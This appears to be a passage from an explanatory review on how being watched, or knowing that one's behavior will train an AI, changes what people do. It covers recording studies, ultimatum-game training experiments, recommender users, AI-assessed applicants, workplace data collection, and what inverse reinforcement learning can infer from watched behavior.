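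Researchers can also hide the timing of the recordings, as Christensen and Hazzard did in a 1983 study of families. People who don't know when the recorder is running can't limit their best behavior to those times. They could be careful all the time, but that is tiring, so hiding the timing probably brings recorded behavior closer to normal.

### An hour of video and a day of audio

For *Day by Day, Hour by Hour* (2019), Bergelson, Amatuni and colleagues recorded the same 44 babies on video and on audio, at six and seven months old. For the video, researchers fitted the baby with a hat or headband carrying two small cameras, put a third camera on a tripod, and left for an hour. On a different day, the baby wore a vest with an audio recorder from waking until bedtime. The researchers counted concrete nouns, such as "shoe" and "arm," that people said to the baby or clearly within its hearing.

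The hour of video lasted about a tenth as long as the baby's waking day, so a typical hour would have contained about a tenth of the day's nouns. Across twelve measures, such as nouns from mothers and nouns in questions, the video contained an average of 31 percent of the day's count. Overall, babies heard two to four times as many nouns per minute on video.

Parents may talk more when they know a camera is running, and Bergelson and colleagues cite earlier researchers who associated hour-long videos with "best behavior." But the videos may also have been recorded during a busier part of the day. Parents would have scheduled the visits for when the baby was likely to be alert, while the audio also included quiet periods.

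The researchers tested this by comparing each family's video with the same clock hour on the audio day, such as two to three in the afternoon. The extra speech disappeared, with eight of the twelve measures not differing significantly and the other four higher on the audio. Timing can therefore explain the difference in quantity without any reaction to the camera.

Researchers filmed during weekday working hours, and more than half of the videos contained no nouns from fathers. Fathers spoke more in the matching audio hour, so their presence could have raised the audio figures and hidden a reaction to the camera. But nouns from mothers did not differ significantly between the video and the matching hour, which makes a hidden reaction less likely.

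The comparison also can't detect a reaction common to both recordings, because families knew about the audio recorder too. Parents could pause it, and some may have done so during an argument. The families had agreed to let researchers record them at home, which many parents refuse to do.

Timing doesn't explain why parents asked more questions on video. The table gives the share of nouns that occurred in questions and in statements.

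| Recording | In questions | In statements |
|---|---|---|
| Video hour | 26% | 40% |
| Same clock hour on audio | 21% | 49% |
| Hour with the most nouns on audio | 17% | 47% |
| Whole day of audio | 19% | 50% |

Parents may have asked more questions in the videos because they were performing for the camera, or because the equipment gave them something to ask about. "Hat" and "camera" were among the ten most common nouns in the videos, and babies often needed coaxing to wear the gear. Neither "vest" nor "recorder" was a top word in the audio recordings. Bergelson and colleagues hadn't expected the difference in questions and tested it only after noticing it, so it needs to be confirmed. If the difference holds up, an AI system that learned how parents talk from these videos would overestimate how often they ask questions and mention hats.

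The videos were a better guide to how families compared with one another than to the actual figures for each family. On ten of the twelve measures, families with more nouns per minute on video also tended to have more on the audio. The average correlation for those ten implies that video and audio would put a random pair of families in the same order about 72 percent of the time.

This distinction matters when researchers extrapolate from short recordings. In 1995, Hart and Risley used about 30 hours of data per family to estimate that, by age four, children in families on public assistance had heard over 30 million fewer words than children of professionals. If short sessions tripled the rate of speech in every family, the estimated gap would be three times too large, though the ratio between the groups would be correct. If the sessions increased speech more in professional families than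 in the others, the ratio would also be wrong.

### Whether people forget the camera

Researchers who film people often assume that their subjects soon forget the camera. As Hazel notes in *The Paradox from Within*, some expect it to become a piece of furniture that nobody pays much attention to. Others search their recordings for remarks about it, find few, and conclude that it wasn't intrusive.

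Hazel examined remarks people made about being recorded, using recordings from an international university in Denmark. In one, a researcher switched on the equipment and left a student, Sara, with a study counselor. Sara laughed, looked at the audio recorder and commented on how strange it was. The counselor hoped Sara could forget about it and offered to have it switched off. Sara declined, saying that people just have to get used to being recorded, and they began the meeting.

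If Sara never mentioned the recorder again, that would be weak evidence that she had forgotten it, because she and the counselor had just more or less agreed that they should ignore it. Their silence could itself be a reaction to being recorded, since they knew the researcher wanted an ordinary meeting and could help by acting as though nothing unusual was happening.

In another meeting, a woman named Mari broke off to tell the audio recorder, "for the record," that she was not a hack writer. Tod, the man she was talking to, laughed immediately and teased her for saying it. Neither seemed surprised or confused by the reference to the recording. Hazel concludes that in this case, at least, people had not simply forgotten the recorder. He also doubts that the whole meeting was a performance for the tape, because Mari's aside was funny only as an interruption of something else.

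People can therefore be aware of a recorder without being affected by it. Someone who jokes about it may otherwise talk as usual, and someone who never mentions it may be choosing every word with care, so whether people mention the recorder is not a reliable sign of its effect. Their statements that they forgot the camera are no more reliable, for the reasons that apply to other self-reports about filming.

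Speer and Hutchby (2003), in *From ethics to analytics*, propose studying remarks about the recorder instead of treating them as contamination. Using recordings from three research settings, they describe how people bring up the recorder for their own purposes. This is a good reason to keep such remarks in the data, but it doesn't help researchers find out how the conversation would have gone without a recorder. A 2009 reprint of the article includes a critical reply by Martyn Hammersley titled "'Analytics' are no substitute for methodology."

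Long studies give people more time to get used to being recorded, but researchers don't always measure whether they do. In *How do they eat* (Li, Ariell and colleagues, 2026), 19 university students in New Zealand and China documented their meals in photos, video or text for 90 days. To make the Chinese students feel less observed, the researcher posted all his own meals in a group chat. Li, Ariell and colleagues suggest that reactivity may have declined over time and that the students' responses became more natural once they were observing him.

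That is possible, but his posts could also have taught students what a suitable meal looked like. He checked their entries every morning and prompted them about any problems, which regularly reminded them that he was watching. The Chinese students also left their campus canteens after about five weeks, and most went home, so any change in their later entries could have come from eating their mothers' cooking.

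Li and colleagues report that almost no new themes appeared after about the first two weeks in either setting. If students had at first hidden important reasons for their choices and later relaxed, new themes should have emerged. This is some evidence against a dramatic change, but the themes concerned why students ate what they did. For example, a student could cite "no time to cook" throughout the study and still eat twice as many instant noodles by the end.

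The better evidence for habituation comes from studies that track the behavior itself, such as Leonard and Masatu's study of Tanzanian clinicians over a single visit. The hospital staff with tracking badges took far longer than those clinicians to return to their usual behavior. A family filmed by a linguist has less at stake than the hospital staff and may well relax sooner, but this is a guess based on motives, and the dinner and baby recordings did not measure it.

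To test whether families get used to being filmed, researchers could compare behavior in the first and eighth weeks of filming, starting different families in different months so that the season wouldn't affect the comparison. They would also need a hidden record from before the filming, with the families' consent to its use. Without one, steady behavior could mean either that a family never reacted to the camera or that it never stopped reacting.

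## People who know their behavior will train a machine

The nurses, police officers and families in the studies above were reacting to people who might see what they did. People who know their behavior will train an AI system have another reason to act differently, which is to influence what the system learns. For example, a listener may press "like" on a song they dislike because they want to hear more of that genre. They might do this even if they were certain no human would see the like.

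The motive is sometimes malicious. *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023) gives the example of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be racist, sexist and antisemitic, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours.

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, model this motive for a person using a recommender, the software that picks the next song or video. At each step *t*, the recommender offers an item *Zₜ*. The person responds with a behavior *Bₜ*, such as watching or skipping, and gets a payoff *U*(*Bₜ*, *Zₜ*). A naive user chooses whatever pays most at that moment. A strategic user chooses a way of responding that maximizes the expected total over all *T* steps:

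E[*U*(*B*₁, *Z*₁) + *U*(*B*₂, *Z*₂) + … + *U*(*B*_T, *Z*_T)]

A strategic user may skip a video they would enjoy because they expect their behavior now to affect what the recommender offers later. Suppose watching a cat video is worth 2 to someone and skipping it is worth nothing. They believe that watching will lead to ten more cat videos worth 1 each, and that skipping will lead to ten varied videos worth 1.5 each. Watching gives a total of 12 and skipping gives 15, so they skip the video.

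In this model, people's behavior should depend on how they think the system learns and whether they expect to use it again, whereas image concern depends on who is looking. Almog's workers followed AI advice less when somebody could see them do it, and they weren't trying to teach the AI anything.

### Rejecting unfair offers to train an AI

Much of the experimental evidence on training comes from the ultimatum game. One player, the proposer, suggests how to split a sum of money, and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, but people often reject offers below about 30 percent of the total.

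Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, ran five experiments with the ultimatum game. They told some responders that their choices would train an AI proposer and said nothing about training to the others. Responders who thought they were training the AI rejected more unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training. Each experiment had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a press release from WashU, the researchers' university.

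The 2023 paper describes two such experiments. Participants played 24 rounds online, each over how to split $10, with half the offers coming from an AI and half from another person. The offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted $3 or less as unfair. Everyone knew there would be a later session. In the first experiment, the training group expected to play that session against the AI they had trained. The second experiment added a group who expected that only other participants would face the AI they had trained.

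The table compares each training group with its control group. The last column shows how much more often the training group rejected unfair offers, as a standardized difference calculated from the published test statistics. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

| Experiment | Who would face the trained AI | Training group | Control group | Standardized difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
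| First | The participant | 110 | 103 | 0.36 |
| Second | The participant | 127 | 101 | 0.62 |
| Second | Other participants | 107 | 101 | 0.69 |

All three differences are statistically significant. People who trained the AI for strangers rejected unfair offers about as often as people who trained it for themselves. In the second experiment, both training groups also accepted slightly fewer fair offers, mainly because they turned down more offers of $4. Whether an offer came from a person or an AI made no significant difference.

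Fairness cost players a few cents in the 2023 experiments, though WashU describes the cost as "a few bucks." The researchers drew one round at random and paid 5 percent of what the participant had earned in it. Rejecting a $2 offer cost 10 cents if that round came up, and less than half a cent on average. Even someone who rejected every unfair offer would have lost about 5 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less willing to sacrifice larger sums.

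Participants in the 2024 study could later play again, and this time the researchers told them that their choices would not train an AI. Those who had trained one before still behaved as they had during training, so the second session did not show how they normally behave. In the German intensive care unit, by contrast, use of hand rub returned to normal as soon as the observer left.

Treiman and colleagues conclude that the new behavior had become a habit. That is possible, but the 2023 sessions took about six minutes, which is a short time to form a habit. The participants may instead have wanted to be consistent, or the first session may have convinced them that rejecting a low offer was right. Some may also have remembered what they thought the researchers wanted.

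### Whether the players meant to teach the AI

These experiments give good evidence that telling people their behavior will train an AI can change their choices, but weaker evidence that people make those changes in order to teach it. The researchers didn't ask participants about their motives, and Kool told WashU that participants might not have been thinking about future consequences and "could just be taking the easy way out" by following their natural urge to reject unfair offers.

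Participants' behavior also depended little on who stood to benefit. TRIADS, the university institute that funded the research, describes a version in which participants knew that nobody in the study would face the AI. They still rejected more unfair offers than the control group. This makes it less likely that they acted out of self-interest, or that they trained the AI well for strangers in the hope that strangers would do the same for them. They may have cared about how the AI would treat people outside the study, or the mention of training may have made them think about fairness.

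A webcam icon is another possible explanation. In the 2023 experiments, the training groups saw the icon in every round, with a reminder that the offer would train an AI, while the control groups saw neither. The icon may have made participants feel watched and affected them in the same way as a picture of eyes. The average effect in the watching eyes literature is small, so the icon probably doesn't explain the whole difference in the second experiment, but it would have been easy to show it to the control groups too.

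*Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) reversed the AI's role. Participants still decided whether to accept offers, but their decisions now trained an AI responder that would later receive proposals from them or from other participants. Participants who expected to make those proposals and wanted the most money should have accepted every low offer, because this would have earned them money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers from them later.

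Participants rejected unfair offers anyway. Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely on intuition more than calculation when they train AI. The rejections are evidence against financial calculation, but people could have rejected the offers deliberately because they wanted an AI that refuses greedy proposals.

*Opting In?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2026), the latest follow-up, further supports the idea that people think about how an AI will use their choices. Some participants could choose whether their data would train an AI and whether to read about how it would do so. Most agreed to the training without reading the details, and they behaved much like people who knew nothing about it. Those who read the details rejected more unfair offers. Merely mentioning AI training therefore does not seem to be enough to change people's behavior.

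However, people chose whether to read the explanation, and those who are curious about where their data goes may also care more about fairness. If so, they would have rejected more offers even without reading it. A second experiment found that short and detailed explanations led to similar reading times and similar changes in behavior, but this doesn't solve the problem. The researchers could solve it by randomly assigning some people to read the explanation and testing them on it before the game.

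An experiment could also separate the wish to teach an AI from image concern. Researchers would tell one group that an AI would learn from their choices but no person would see them, and another that a researcher would read their choices but no AI would learn from them. If only the first group rejected more unfair offers than a control group, image concern would be a poor explanation for the increase.

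### Listeners who steer a recommender

Image concern should matter less in a music app, because few people think it is morally wrong to skip a song. Cen and colleagues built a music player, recruited 750 people online to use it, and analyzed data from 657 of them. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions. Songs played at random throughout, so any difference in behavior between the groups had to come from what the researchers had told them.

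The researchers told half of the participants that the study would end with personalized recommendations, and the other half that it was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they also told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes than before, and others that it would give more weight to how long people listened to each song. The rest received no new information.

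People who expected recommendations rated 3.6 more songs with a like or dislike than people who didn't. They also skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have sorted through songs to show the algorithm their taste, and to have enjoyed the music less as a result.

What people were told about the algorithm also affected how many songs they rated. Those who thought it used likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs, compared with 6.4 for those who thought it used listening time. This result is more open to demand characteristics, since telling people that an algorithm tracks the like button comes close to asking them to press it.

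Cen and colleagues reply that people who were told about listening time rated 3.0 fewer songs than people who were told nothing, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. They infer that people already believe that likes matter, and press the button less when they learn that something else matters more. That is plausible, but people may also press fewer buttons simply because they are thinking about how long to listen.

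The effect of expecting recommendations is harder to attribute to demand characteristics. Each participant saw only one description of the study, which didn't say which actions the algorithm would learn from. The effect on ratings was also larger among people who used Spotify or similar services more than once a week (4.7 extra ratings, compared with 1.5 for less frequent users). The frequent users presumably had more use for good recommendations and more practice at getting them.

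The strategic model doesn't explain one result well. If people changed their ratings to get better recommendations, information about the algorithm should have had the most effect on those who expected recommendations, but the researchers found no strong evidence of this. People who expected none may have carried over habits from Spotify. They may also have wanted to help the algorithm get things right, much as some ultimatum game players may have wanted to train a fair AI for strangers.

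After the experiment, the researchers asked participants whether they had ever tried to "talk" to their algorithm or hide things from it. About 47 percent described doing so on real platforms. This number is rough because the question included examples that made the behavior sound normal, and because ChatGPT classified the answers. The percentage had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across ten attempts.

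The answers are more useful as examples of what people do. One participant hated a song but gave it a thumbs-up because they loved the band and wanted more punk. Another withheld likes from songs they enjoyed so that they wouldn't get too much of the same artist. A third clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they enjoyed, and even left the room with something playing, to stop YouTube from pigeonholing them. The first participant was trying to help the algorithm and the third to confuse it, but both left likes that didn't match their tastes.

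### Applicants who expect an AI to judge them

Job applicants may behave differently when they expect an AI rather than a person to assess them. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies of this, with 13,342 participants in total. People described themselves as more analytical and less intuitive when they thought an AI would assess them. Applicants usually want to get the job, regardless of what the software learns from them, so this change reflects image concern or a wish to pass a test.

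In one of the studies, some people described how they approach tasks without any mention of an assessment. They averaged 5.42 for analytical thinking on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.60 among people who expected a human assessor and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. Expecting an AI therefore raised scores more than twice as much as expecting a human did. Goergen and colleagues treat the unassessed group's average as an approximation of the truth, though people in that group also knew that researchers would read their answers.

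Small shifts can matter when an employer uses a cutoff. The researchers calculate that if the employer accepted only people who scored above 6, 27 percent of participants would get the job under AI assessment but not under human assessment. Some of this difference would probably appear even if humans did both assessments, because people's answers vary from one time to the next. Comparing the 27 percent with the share who would pass only under human assessment would show how much of it is due to the AI.

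In another study, participants' answers determined whether they could join a pool of paid research participants. They ranked eight qualities, four analytical and four intuitive, by how well each described them. The ranks of the four analytical qualities add up to a score from 10 to 26, and a lower score means a more analytical self-description. The median was 18, the midpoint, for people who expected a human assessor and 16 for those who expected an algorithm.

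Goergen and colleagues trace the effect to a belief that AI values analysis over emotion and intuition. To test this, they asked some people to write down why their expectations about the algorithm might be wrong, and these people described themselves much as people facing a human assessor did. In a further study, people who wrote down why the algorithm might be able to focus on emotions and intuition presented themselves as even less analytical than people who expected a human assessor.

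The last instruction was a strong hint about which answer would be well received, so it is partly a demand characteristic. That doesn't weaken the explanation much, because the researchers claim that applicants give whatever answer they think the assessor wants. It does suggest that employers could change how applicants describe themselves just by describing their software differently. The same could be true of AI training. Treiman and colleagues never told their players how the AI would learn, and expect that players would behave differently if they knew the AI's goal.

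The field evidence is weaker. The researchers advertised two identical event-planning jobs on Upwork, one with a human assessor and one with an AI. The 278 applicants rated themselves on a 7-point scale from intuitive to analytical, and their ratings averaged 4.02 for the human assessor and 4.41 for the AI. But the researchers couldn't properly randomize who saw which advertisement, and the application form asked people to convince their assessor. All of these studies also measure how people describe themselves, so they don't show whether people think more analytically when an AI is assessing them.

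### Keystrokes at Meta

Companies are now collecting training data from employees, who may be influenced more by fear of their employer than by any wish to teach an AI. In April 2026, Meta announced that it would record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots on its American employees' work computers. Roytburg (2026) reports in *Meta will start tracking employees’ screens and keystrokes to train AI tools* that the company wanted to teach AI models basic computer skills, such as using dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts. Meta told employees in a memo that they could help just by doing their daily work.

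Meta employees could not opt out of the program at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition against it, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared the data would help build AI that could replace them. In June, Meta let employees pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. It then halted the program after an engineer found that people across the company could access the data, including private conversations, a halt that *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported on June 22.

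Nobody has published data on whether Meta's employees behaved differently while the software was running. The petition shows that many of them objected, but people can object to monitoring and still work as usual. Meta has not said whether it ever used the data to train a model. Business Standard reports that the program was still suspended two months after the halt, and that Meta said participation would be optional if the program resumed.

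The effect probably depended on what the software was recording. Using dropdown menus unnaturally all day would be tiring, and one person's clicks would make little difference to a model trained on thousands of people. But moving a private conversation to a phone takes almost no effort. So the mouse movements may be fairly typical of how people use computers, while the messages are less typical of what they talk about.

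Meta may have the data to test this. The program covered only employees in the United States, so the company could use records it already kept, such as the number of messages sent, to compare these employees with colleagues in other countries before, during and after the recording. Layoffs would complicate the comparison, because people who fear for their jobs may change how they work whether or not their keystrokes are logged. Roytburg reports that Meta was preparing to cut up to 20 percent of its workforce, with the first layoffs expected in May.

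### Cameras in factories and mock kitchens

Robot developers need millions of hours of video showing how people use their hands, and India has become one of the main places to record it. NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026) describes a textile factory in the southern city of Karur where workers wear GoPro cameras or smart glasses. Shoba Kirubakaran, who packs aprons there, was wearing a camera for the third time when a reporter told her the footage would train robots to do her job. "Nobody told me anything about it," she said.

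A worker who doesn't know what the footage is for can't be trying to influence what a robot learns, but she can still react to the camera. She may pack faster than usual if she thinks the company is checking her speed, or fold more carefully if she thinks it is checking quality. Not telling workers what the footage is for therefore removes only one reason for them to change their behavior, and it is unfair to people whose jobs may be at stake.

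If garment workers have hidden shortcuts like those in Bernstein's phone factory, they may go back to the official method when someone hands them a camera, and the robot will learn the slower way. Workers who know they are training a robot might also keep their best tricks to themselves. Both possibilities are speculation, because NPR gives no measurements of how people worked with and without the cameras.

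Objectways, a company in the same city that sells this kind of footage, also records its own staff in a mock three-bedroom house. A woman films herself chopping onions in the kitchen. Elsewhere in the company, young men with cameras on their heads use robot claws to screw bottle caps on and off about 100 times. These employees know they are teaching a machine, and one of them told NPR, "The robot is like a child."

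The staff are giving demonstrations, so there is no unwatched version of the work to compare them with. Someone demonstrating how to chop an onion may go slowly and keep their hands in view, which could make the footage better for teaching a robot to hold a knife. The footage would be a worse guide to how finely people chop onions at home, or whether they wipe the counter afterwards. Nobody seems to have compared the mock kitchen with real ones.

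### Recordings of pediatric emergencies

Some hospitals now record the treatment of critically ill children and use AI to document procedures and assess how well the team performed. The recordings can also train new models. De Masi and colleagues expect staff to behave differently when recorded, and worry that these models will learn a performance instead of ordinary practice. Staff may hide their emotions, avoid appropriate but unconventional treatments, or put actions that look good on the record ahead of their own clinical judgment.

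The second change could do the most harm. Suppose a doctor would normally depart from the protocol for a child with an unusual condition, but follows it because lawyers might watch the video. The child gets worse care, and the training data gains another case in which an experienced doctor followed the protocol. De Masi and colleagues cite survey evidence that about half of physicians oppose recording clinical encounters, partly because they worry about lawsuits.

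However, their article is a position paper with no new measurements. Its evidence comes from other settings, such as hand hygiene audits, and from studies in which staff described how recording had affected them. In the middle of a resuscitation, staff may be too busy to think about the camera. When the phone workers in Bernstein's study were very busy, they kept using their shortcuts in front of managers. If emergency staff are similar, recording might affect what they say to each other and to the parents more than how they treat the child.

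It would also be hard to tell whether staff were reacting to the AI or to the people who might watch, because the same recording may be used to train staff, review the quality of care and develop algorithms. A nurse who speaks more clearly than usual could be trying to help the software follow her, impress her supervisor or protect herself in court.

De Masi and colleagues suggest comparing how teams communicate with and without recording. Researchers would still need some record of what teams did when they weren't being recorded. Data that the equipment already collects, such as when a defibrillator delivered shocks, would show some of the treatment but not the conversation.

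## What a value learner can infer from watched behavior

Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward that would explain people's behavior, where the reward represents what they want and what they want to avoid. This requires an assumption about how people turn goals into actions. If a system assumed that people always choose the best option, it could explain a nurse who usually washes her hands but sometimes forgets only by inferring that she doesn't care whether she washes them.

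Researchers therefore usually assume that people choose better options more often, but not always. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, list this assumption, called Boltzmann rationality, among the three most common in the field. For a single choice, it makes the chance of an action rise exponentially with its reward:

P(*a*) ∝ exp(*R*(*a*))

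Here *a* is the action, *R* is its reward, and ∝ means "is proportional to." If the nurse can only wash or skip, it follows that:

ln(P(wash) / P(skip)) = *R*(wash) − *R*(skip)

The left side is the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds. If it is positive, the learner infers that washing is worth more to her than skipping. The full model also has a setting for how erratic people are, which is 1 here. According to Skalse and Abate, a learner that gets this setting wrong will still rank the options correctly.

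### Adding an observer to the model

Nothing in this formula depends on who is looking. The simplest way to include an observer is to add a term, *S*, that counts only when the person believes somebody is watching:

Unwatched: P(*a*) ∝ exp(*R*(*a*))

Watched: P(*a*) ∝ exp(*R*(*a*) + *S*(*a*))

If every record comes from watched people, the data determine only the sum of *R* and *S*. Adding 1 to *R*(wash) and subtracting 1 from *S*(wash) changes no prediction about watched behavior. A value learner therefore can't use these records to distinguish a nurse who cares about infection from one who cares about the auditor.

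In a hypothetical ward, nurses wash their hands 30 percent of the time when unwatched and 60 percent when watched. The table shows what a learner would infer if it ignored the observer's effect.

| Records | Washing | Log-odds | Inferred preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All unwatched | 30% | −0.85 | Skipping |
| All watched | 60% | +0.41 | Washing |
| Half and half, unlabeled | 45% | −0.20 | Skipping, but only slightly |

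The sign changes between the first two rows. The difference between them, 1.25, is how much the observer adds to the appeal of washing. It corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.5, close to the 3.2 that Wu and colleagues measured in Taiwan.

The mixed sample doesn't solve the problem, because it averages 45 percent, while the nurses in this ward wash either 30 or 60 percent of the time. The result also depends on how often the auditors watch. If they watched more than two thirds of the recorded moments, the log-odds would become positive, so hiring more auditors could change the learner's conclusion about what nurses value.

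Collecting more watched records narrows the learner's estimate of the log-odds without bringing it closer to the unwatched value of −0.85. The 95 percent interval runs from just above 0 to 0.81 with 100 records, and from 0.37 to 0.45 with 10,000.

Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper limit on a learner's error when the demonstrator acts on a slightly different reward from the true one, for example because they have misunderstood the task. One part of this limit shrinks as demonstrations accumulate, but the other depends on how badly the demonstrator's behavior serves the true reward, and more demonstrations cannot remove it. An audience can shift behavior in the same way, although the proof covers only small shifts.

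### How wrong the learner can be

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) asked how far people can depart from a standard model before a learner draws false conclusions about their reward. In a 2024 paper, they also measured the size of the error. They proved that a learner using the Boltzmann model can tolerate a wrong assumption about behavior only if people act as the model would predict for a reward close to their real one.

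Watched nurses fit this description in one respect, because they act as though washing were worth 1.25 more to them. The key question is whether the shifted reward is close to the original. On the scale that Skalse and Abate use, the distance between two rewards is 0 if they rank every course of action the same way, and it can be at most 1. In the invented ward the distance is 1, because the learner reverses the order of the two options.

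If nurses washed their hands 60 percent of the time when unwatched and 80 percent when watched, the distance would be 0, since washing more often than not implies a preference for washing in both cases. The learner would still overestimate how strongly they prefer it. That could cause trouble when an assistant has to weigh hand washing against, say, answering a patient's call sooner.

Skalse and Abate also prove that when behavior varies smoothly with reward, an arbitrarily small change in behavior can produce a large error. For example, a nurse who washes 51 percent of the time appears to prefer washing, while one who washes 49 percent appears to prefer skipping. Skalse and Abate see this sensitivity as a serious challenge to learning people's preferences from behavior. It is less alarming here, because someone who barely prefers one option loses little if an assistant picks the other. The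 nurses in the invented ward are not close to indifferent in either condition, so this reassurance doesn't apply to them.

### Which behavior shows what people value

Even if the hospital kept both kinds of record and the learner knew *R* and *S* exactly, someone would still have to decide whether an assistant should act on *R* alone or on the sum. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behavior alone can't separate what people want from how well they pursue it. For example, a nurse who skips cleaning her hands may value the few seconds she saves, or she may value clean hands and forget. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't resolve this, and neither does observing her in more settings. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs normative assumptions, which it can't get from observation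 alone.

The best argument for learning from watched behavior is that people often endorse how they act when watched. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, discuss meta-preferences, or preferences about one's own preferences, such as wishing one didn't have racist or sexist instincts. A manager who treats job applicants fairly when a colleague sits in, and less fairly when alone, may be ashamed of the difference. An observer can also remind people to do what they already know they should. The nurses in Jena, for example, already knew when to clean their hands. An assistant that learned only from their unwatched behavior might help them continue a lapse they regret.

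The best argument for learning from unwatched behavior is that people who are watched act partly on the observer's preferences. The phone workers Bernstein studied gave up faster methods when managers were near, and readers seem to have avoided harmless articles after learning about government surveillance. A system trained on those records would learn what managers or governments wanted to see. If it were trained on public rallies in a dictatorship, it might infer that nearly everyone loves the leader.

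Franklin and colleagues describe theories on which a person's real interests are what they would want with full information, enough time and no pressure. People are often under pressure when they are watched, but even unwatched they may lack information or time. A tired nurse at four in the morning, for example, has little time to reflect.

They also point out that people may feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments, and cite research finding that emotional decisions can be more consistent than unemotional ones. This only indirectly supports using unwatched behavior as evidence of true preferences, because people can be very emotional in front of a crowd, such as at a football match, and quite unemotional alone.

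Whether watched or unwatched behavior is the better guide to people's values depends on why being watched changes what they do. One useful clue is whether people seek out the observer. Someone who pays a trainer to watch them exercise probably wants to behave the way they do when watched, whereas a worker in the phone factory wanted more curtains to block the view. The clue is imperfect, since a person may hire a trainer only to learn technique, and most people can't choose who watches them at work.

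The purpose of the system matters too. If a hospital wants to predict how much hand rub the night shift will use, it should learn from unwatched nights, whatever the nurses value. If it wants to decide how an assistant should help the nurses, it should also consider patients' interests, so a nurse's real preference for skipping hand rub would not be a good reason to help her skip it.

### Behavior meant to teach

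People who know that a machine is learning from them may try to be informative rather than impressive. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a robot. Both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows what it is. The paper proves that acting as if the robot weren't there is generally not the person's best strategy.

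In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a person makes two items, in any combination of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a staple is worth 0.51 to the person and a paperclip 0.49. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that assumes people act as if alone would take this as a sign of a real preference for staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, slightly misrepresenting their taste, they lose 0.02, but the robot infers that they are indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The researchers conclude that designers should expect this sort of behavior from users.

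People change their behavior in order to teach. In *Showing versus Doing*, Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016) analyzed how 59 people moved around a grid on a screen. Some only had to reach a goal, while others had to show a partner where it was. Those showing the goal more often took a route that ruled out the other possible goals. For two of the three goals, they did so in an average of 1.82 out of three trials, compared with 1.05 for those who only had to reach it.

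In a second experiment, with 58 people, colored tiles were either safe or took away points. People who were showing the task went out of their way to visit different safe colors and sometimes walked in loops. On average, they returned to already visited squares 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for people doing the task. A standard learning algorithm that made no allowance for teaching inferred the true rewards more accurately from the behavior of people who were showing the task.

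An audience made behavior a better guide to the reward in this experiment but a worse one in the invented ward, because the demonstrators stood to gain from different things. Ho and colleagues paid people a bonus when their partner learned the right lesson. A nurse under audit gains by looking careful, whether or not the auditor learns what she is really like.

In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) show why it is risky for a robot to interpret people as teachers, even though teaching is informative. In their example, a robot has to work out whether walking on the grass is allowed. If it is, a literal person, who is just trying to get somewhere, uses the grass half the time and the pavement the other half. A teacher always uses the grass, to show that it is allowed.

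Suppose the robot starts out thinking the grass is equally likely to be allowed or forbidden, and then sees someone stay on the pavement. If it assumes the person is literal, it should be two-thirds sure that the grass is forbidden. If it assumes the person is a teacher, it should be certain, because a teacher would have used the grass if it were allowed. But if the grass was allowed and the person was just walking home, assuming a teacher has made the robot certain of something false.

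Milli and Dragan prove that this mistake is never less costly than the opposite one, in any game where the person and the robot receive the same payoff. They rank the combinations from best to worst, allowing for ties:

1. A teacher with a robot that expects a teacher
2. A teacher with a robot that expects a literal person
3. A literal person with a robot that expects a literal person
4. A literal person with a robot that expects a teacher

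The proof shows in three steps that each combination of person and robot does at least as well as the next. A robot designed for teachers does at least as well with them as any other robot, including one designed for literal people. By definition, a teacher does at least as well as a literal person when paired with a robot designed for literal people. That robot also does at least as well with literal people as a robot designed for teachers does.

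The proof doesn't apply to people who have something to hide, because their payoff differs from the learner's. In the invented ward, a learner that takes watched behavior literally infers the opposite of what the nurses prefer.

Milli and Dragan also tested both kinds of robot on the demonstrations from Ho and colleagues' second experiment. Even when people had been asked to teach, the robot designed for literal behavior did slightly better, though not significantly so. One reason is that only 70 percent of those asked to teach fitted the teaching model better than the literal one. In simulations with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot designed for teaching fell to 90 percent. That would still have beaten the literal robot, so the mixture explains only part of the result.

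A model that predicts behavior more accurately won't necessarily be better at inferring people's goals. Milli and Dragan compare two models of how people act on an invented data set. One makes the observed actions four times as likely as the other does, but is slightly worse at recovering people's goals. Its advantage comes mainly from predicting an action that reveals the goal under either model, and it does worse on the only ambiguous action.

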